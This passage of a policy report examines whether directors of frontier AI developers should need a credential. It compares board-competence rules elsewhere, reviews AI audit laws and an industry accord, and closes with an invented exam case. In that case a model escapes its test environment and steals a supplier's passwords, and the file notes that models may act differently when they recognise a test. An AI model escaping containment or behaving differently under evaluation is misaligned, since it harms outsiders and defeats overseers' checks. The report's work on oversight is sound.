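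The European Central Bank assesses directors of the euro area's largest banks on their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time. It also assesses whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs, so one member can supply what another lacks. Under its 2021 guide, it generally presumes that an ordinary outside director has enough experience after three recent years in relevant senior management. The European Central Bank can still approve a candidate with less experience if the candidate's bank explains what makes up for the shortfall, and it can make approval conditional on training.

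Here, a course fills a specific gap in a candidate's knowledge after a supervisor has found it. That is probably the best use of a course, but the supervisor needs enough expert staff to find such gaps. Banking supervisors have dealt with thousands of directors, whereas a new AI regulator would have as few examples to draw on as an exam panel.

### Do the rules improve boards?

The best evidence concerns financial experts. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. They compared each company's share price movement in the three days around the announcement of the appointment with what the wider market would predict. By this measure, prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise, but did not move when the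 member had other financial expertise, such as experience supervising accountants.

That result favours the SEC's narrower first definition over the one it adopted. But share prices reflect what investors expect from an appointment, not how well the director later oversees the company. The companies in the sample also chose their experts freely, and a company that appoints one only to avoid an embarrassing disclosure might benefit less.

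Expertise can also lead a board to take more risk. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it. The study shows a correlation and does not test a legal requirement, but it offers the plausible explanation that the experts supported risks that looked worthwhile for shareholders at the time.

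This finding suggests that putting experts on boards may not reduce catastrophic risk. A director who understands frontier models well might see the danger in restarting a training run, or might feel confident enough to approve it. The decision depends partly on whose losses the director considers, which a test of knowledge can't determine.

Evidence on the compulsory courses is thinner. A training requirement could discourage companies from appointing first-time directors, who must spend days on training that experienced directors can skip. Mak (2026), in *All Trained Up with No Place to Go?*, counted 1,639 appointments of independent directors at Singapore's listed companies between January 2021 and April 2026, of which 748 (46%) went to first-time directors. The share was 50% at companies worth more than S$1 billion and 44% at small ones.

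So the rule has not closed Singapore's boards to newcomers. Mak's figures can't show whether it had a smaller effect, because they start two years after the training became compulsory. A study of that effect would also have to separate it from the effects of other rules. When a nine-year limit on independent directors' terms took effect, appointments jumped to 490 in 2024 and then fell to 192 in 2025. Mak did not try to measure whether trained directors oversee their companies better.

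The figures give an idea of how many people a compulsory course needs to support itself. Mak expects 82 to 92 first-time independent directors in 2026, and three approved programmes compete for them. The programmes also sell places to aspiring directors, many of whom, he warns, will spend thousands of dollars and never get a board seat. On the assumptions used earlier, a course for frontier AI companies might have a dozen new directors a year, so it would probably need a subsidy or a high price.

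### Which designs depend on a certificate

| Rule | What counts as proof | When it applies | Who judges | Certificate or test result needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Passing the official test, or an exemption | Within two years of registration | A government institute | Yes, unless exempt |
| Malaysia | Completing the official course | After appointment | The exchange | Record of completion |
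| Singapore | Attending a listed course | Within a year of appointment | The company, then the exchange | Record of attendance |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Training of no fixed kind | Set by national law | National authorities | No |
| Financial expert | Five attributes gained through experience | When the company reports | The board | No |
| SEC cybersecurity proposal (dropped) | Experience, qualifications or other knowledge | When the company reports | The board | No, but it could count |
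| Bank directors | The person's record, and sometimes an interview | Before or around appointment | A supervisor, or the bank for some UK directors | No |

The rules in India, Malaysia and Singapore are the three that depend on a certificate or a test result. In each case, a public body or the exchange chose the specific test or courses, and so could decide what directors would study. Other accredited certifications do not count. To teach directors about sustainability, Singapore's exchange added a module to the course it already required.

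The laws also set different deadlines. A first-time director in Singapore can vote for almost a year before attending a course, and one in India can vote for two years before passing the test. This does little harm when most of a board's work repeats every year, because an untrained director can learn from colleagues. But for a decision that comes as quickly as OpenAI's restart, directors would need to pass a test before they took their seats, as supervisors require of the chairs of British banks.

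## Whether any existing credential could support a requirement for frontier AI directors

Bank supervisors can reject a director who knows too little about banking, but directors of frontier AI developers face no equivalent check. Lawmakers have begun to regulate the auditors who examine these companies, and six companies have promised to send auditors' reports to a board committee. As of early December 2026, members of these committees did not have to prove that they could understand the reports.

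### What current rules require of boards and auditors

California's SB 53 affects boards mainly through its rules on safety frameworks. A large developer must describe how it institutes "internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out its own safety processes (DLA Piper, 2025). It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. A company could probably meet the governance requirement by describing a committee of directors or managers, and it does not have to state what the members know about AI.

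New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 use much the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a major requirement that an independent third party audit each large developer every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to verification. The legislature's summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, but no qualification for directors. The law firms don't mention one in New York's law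 either.

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. They must list "any relevant certifications or accreditations" they hold, but they don't need to have any. An audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the job, including specialised expertise where the subject calls for it.

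The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence. This is the closest any of these laws comes to naming a credential, but the provision does not concern directors.

SB 813 covers a more select group, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise" and is free from the control of the company it assesses (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must also write procedures for suspending a designation and must review its criteria regularly. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

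In Europe, companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation. They can give oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The teams that evaluate models must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The chapter sets no exam, course or minimum experience for the people who oversee those teams.

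The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives directors the clearest role. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with an external auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive the resulting reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. "Independent" normally describes a director's ties to the company, not what the director knows. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or testing method.

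On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So the directors could receive auditors' reports years before California's registry opens. An auditor who works only under the accord might never have to register, because the registry covers audits of compliance with state law.

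Under AB 1405, an audit report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. These limitations could matter more to a director than the findings, but a director who doesn't understand capability testing may read "we had no access to the training logs" as a formality.

Congress may change some of this. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the proposed federal SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would also put government evaluators inside the companies, and MONITOR would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues mention no qualification for directors in any of the three. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects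 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

### Six tests for a credential that a law could name

If a legislature wanted to require frontier AI directors to hold a credential, it would need a way to tell useful credentials from ones that only look good. The six tests below are one attempt, and their thresholds are judgements with no official authority.

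1. Relevant content: the syllabus names all five subjects of the yardstick, which means at least level 2 on each.
2. A real assessment: someone marks each candidate's work against a published pass rule, and candidates can fail.
3. Independence: frontier developers do not control the exam or supply much of the certifier's income, and the certifier has no strong reason to please them.
4. Renewal and withdrawal: holders must keep their knowledge current, and the certifier can withdraw the credential for misconduct.
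5. Timely updating: a new law or a major incident can enter the assessment within six months.
6. Availability: a capable director from any profession can obtain it before taking a seat on the board.

| Credential | Content | Assessment | Independence | Renewal and withdrawal | Updating | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes, barely | Fails narrowly | Passes |
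| PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| NACD and Carnegie Mellon | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Not stated | Not stated | Passes |
| BlueDot, *Frontier AI Governance* | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Passes | Doubtful |

All four fail on content, although BlueDot's course comes closest, with level 2 on two of the five subjects.

The two professional exams do better on assessment because candidates can fail them. NACD's course also ends in an exam, but NACD publishes no pass mark, so a law could hardly rely on it. BlueDot mentions no exam.

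No frontier developer appears to control any of the four. NACD is marked doubtful because it is an association of directors that also sells membership to companies, so it could end up examining its own customers. BlueDot cites jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a sign of its success, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with both. This conflict of interest is fairly weak while BlueDot's certificate has no legal force, but it would become stronger if those companies' directors needed the certificate to keep their seats.

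The AIGP barely passes on renewal, because a holder can earn most of the credits by listening to podcasts and the IAPP says little about misconduct. It narrowly fails on updating, because a question on the July 2026 break-in could take nearly seven months to reach candidates. PECB's exam follows a standard from December 2023, and ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years.

A director could take PECB's exam now but would need years of experience to become a Lead Auditor. BlueDot's course requires an application, so if a statute required the course, a London nonprofit's admissions staff would decide who could join an American company's board.

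Requiring both the AIGP and BlueDot's certificate would not fix this. A director who held both would have passed a real exam and done some relevant reading, but the exam would not have tested that reading.

### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature could require an existing credential, accept one as partial evidence of competence, add a frontier AI module with an exam to an existing course, or create a new qualification. The table gives a plausible version of each option.

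| Design | Who writes the content | Who grades | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an existing credential | The certifier | The certifier | Every director |
| Accept it as one sign of competence | The law lists the subjects; certifiers write their own exams | The board, which a regulator can overrule | One designated member |
| Add a frontier module | A public agency with outside specialists | Independent examiners | Every member of the safety committee |
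| Create a new qualification | A new certifying body | That body's examiners | Every director |

Naming an existing credential would be the quickest option. The AIGP has no prerequisites and needs about 30 hours of study, so a law could require it of every director within a few months. But directors would spend most of that time on privacy law, discrimination, supplier contracts and similar subjects. Companies could announce that all their directors were certified, but the certificate would not make any of them much better at questioning a safety report. The legislature would also lose control of the content. In 2025 the IAPP dropped a whole domain from its syllabus for reasons that made sense for its members, and it could do so again.

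Under the second design, a company would designate at least one director as competent in frontier AI and publish its reasons. A credential would count as evidence of competence, as would research, regulatory work or experience running evaluations. AB 1405 already treats auditors' certifications in roughly this way, as something to disclose. A professor of machine learning such as Zico Kolter could qualify without taking an introductory exam.

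The weakness is that the board would be judging one of its own members. It would help if a regulator could overrule the board, as the Singapore Exchange can on training exemptions, and if the company had to give separate evidence for each of the five subjects. A company that cited only the AIGP would then have to explain how a privacy-based exam had prepared the director to decide whether to halt a training run.

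The third design would add an assessed module on frontier models to training that directors already take. NACD could teach it alongside its general certification, which uses timed board cases, but a public agency should supply the content. California has a possible starting point, because SB 813 requires its agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those groups exist to advise on standards for verification organisations, so the legislature would have to extend their task.

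Providers could teach the module with existing free material, including BlueDot's readings and the introductory Coursera course that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced in October. Examiners, who might be former directors, regulators or evaluation specialists, would mark a written case and then question each candidate in person. A verification organisation should not examine directors of a company that pays it for assessments.

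Eight companies with four committee members each would produce only 32 candidates. Every committee member would have to pass the module before voting on a training or release decision, and retake it every two years with a new case. Other directors rely on the committee for the detailed work but can be asked to approve its advice, so they could attend a short course without an exam.

In theory, a new qualification could cover the whole job and meet all six tests. It would need a practice analysis, a stock of questions, a pass mark, an appeals procedure and staff, for perhaps a dozen new candidates a year. California's registry gives a rough idea of the cost. The agency that will run it estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Spread over 100 directors, that would be $50,000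 to $100,000 each per year. An exam might well cost less than a registry that also handles misconduct reports, but far fewer people would share the cost.

Creating a qualification for directors would also take a long time. California gave its agency almost 16 months to write criteria for verification organisations and more than two years to open the registry. On a similar schedule, the qualification would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, but the accord's committees are supposed to meet in January 2027.

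The frontier module looks like the best of the four options, and published evidence of competence could serve as a stopgap until it exists. The module would test the people who make the decisions, and there are few enough candidates for examiners to read each one's answers. A company that signed the accord could also adopt it voluntarily by having its board committee examined.

### Objections to requiring any credential

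A certificate could make people trust a board more even if the board is no safer than before. California's legislators saw a similar danger with auditors. The state must display a prominent statement that registering an auditor is not an endorsement, and under SB 813 a completed audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not settle it. A law about directors could copy both provisions, so that a director who approved a release without reading the file could not use a passed exam as a defence.

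Disclaimers are easy to ignore. A better remedy is to publish the subjects that are marked and the past cases, so that outsiders can see what a pass involved. Even then, passing would not guarantee that a director is cautious, as the record of American banks with financially expert boards before 2008 suggests.

Companies might also lose good candidates. A retired general or former chief executive may not want to risk failing an exam. Frontier developers need directors who are willing to confront management as well as directors who understand the models. If the exam required a technical background, it would probably exclude most current members of OpenAI's safety committee.

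The exam should therefore test how a candidate uses evidence, not whether they can build a model. Candidates could take it privately before nomination and retake it with a different case, and only a pass would become public. Some would still refuse, which is a real drawback, but a person who won't spend a few days learning how the company could cause a catastrophe may not be the right person to oversee it.

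Capture is a more serious problem because the market is so small. If ten companies supplied all the candidates for a specialised exam, each would account for about a tenth of the exam fees, and a certifier that failed several directors from one company might worry about losing that company's business. The companies also employ many of the people who know enough to write the questions, and could steer the questions towards what their own safety frameworks already cover.

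The two Californian laws contain usable protections against this. SB 813 bars a verification organisation from accepting payment that depends on the result. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. An exam could apply the same rules to its examiners, and funding it through an equal levy on all frontier developers would prevent any of them from threatening to take their business elsewhere. Specialists in catastrophic risk can also bias the exam, since many of them favour slowing development. Examiners should therefore give marks for the questions a candidate asks, whichever way the candidate would vote.

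Finally, a single certified director could make the others less careful. If one of a committee's four members holds the credential, the other three may wait for her opinion when management asks to restart a run. If she is wrong or absent, the committee has no second check. Under the American rule on financial experts, naming one does not reduce the other directors' duties, but that rule governs legal liability, not how directors behave in a meeting.

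Testing every committee member avoids most of this, which is the main reason to prefer it to designating a single expert. The chair could also ask all members to submit written questions before anyone speaks. If a board can have only one certified member at first, that member should at least speak last.

### An illustration: may the run restart?

The exercise below is an illustration of what a frontier module could assess. The company, its documents and all the figures are invented.

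A developer stopped its largest training run three weeks ago. During a cybersecurity test, one of its models had reached the internet through a wrongly configured server and stolen passwords from a supplier. Management now wants the board's safety committee to approve a restart at tomorrow's meeting. The candidate has 90 minutes, no AI tools and a file of six documents:

- Management's request states that engineers have fixed the cause and that each week of delay costs $40 million.
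- The incident report blames the server. An appendix records that a monitoring alert went off nine days before the theft and that a shift manager closed it without investigating.
- The test results cover 60 trials of a smaller model in the rebuilt environment, with no attempts to escape.
- A letter from an outside reviewer approves the new network settings. The reviewer had no access to the training logs.
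- The safety framework requires an independent test before any restart. A draft revision, written two days ago, leaves out that requirement.
- The monitoring plan covers all training activity by day but only a sample at night.

The candidate votes to approve, refuse or approve with conditions. They give their reasons in up to 600 words and list what they would ask for before the meeting.

The test results are the most technical part. Suppose the model tries to escape once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance of seeing no attempts in 60 trials is 0.999^60, or about 94%. If the full training run contained 20,000 similar tasks, the same model would make about 20 attempts. Candidates don't need to do this calculation, but they should recognise that a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear in 60 trials. They might also point out that a larger model could do things the smaller one couldn't, or that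 a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Two examiners mark each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreement. To pass, a candidate must reach the standard in the right-hand column for all five subjects.

| Subject | Not enough | A passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harms | Treats the theft as an ordinary data breach | Explains that another escape could harm outsiders before the company releases anything |
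| Tests and thresholds | Quotes the framework but misses the draft | Asks which version applies and who approved the change, and does not rely on the draft |
| The decision | Votes without conditions or an explanation | Deals with the dismissed alert as well as the server, and names a result that would stop the run again |
| Limits of the evidence | Takes 60 clean trials as proof | Gives a sound reason why the trials may have missed something |
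| The board's powers | Tells engineers how to rebuild the network, or asks only for reassurance | Commissions an outside check that includes the training logs, and asks who can stop the run at night |

Candidates can vote differently and still pass if they use the evidence well. One might refuse approval for two weeks, order an outside review of the logs and ask management to explain the closed alert. Another might approve once that review is complete, on condition that full monitoring runs at night and that any attempt to leave the environment stops the run automatically. A candidate who refuses only because "the technology is too dangerous" would fail, as would one who approves because competitors are catching up.

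With so few candidates, details of the case would soon reach people who have yet to sit the exam. Examiners could keep the same marking standard but change the problem hidden in the file. For example, next year's file might describe an outside reviewer who saw every log but tested the previous month's version of the model.
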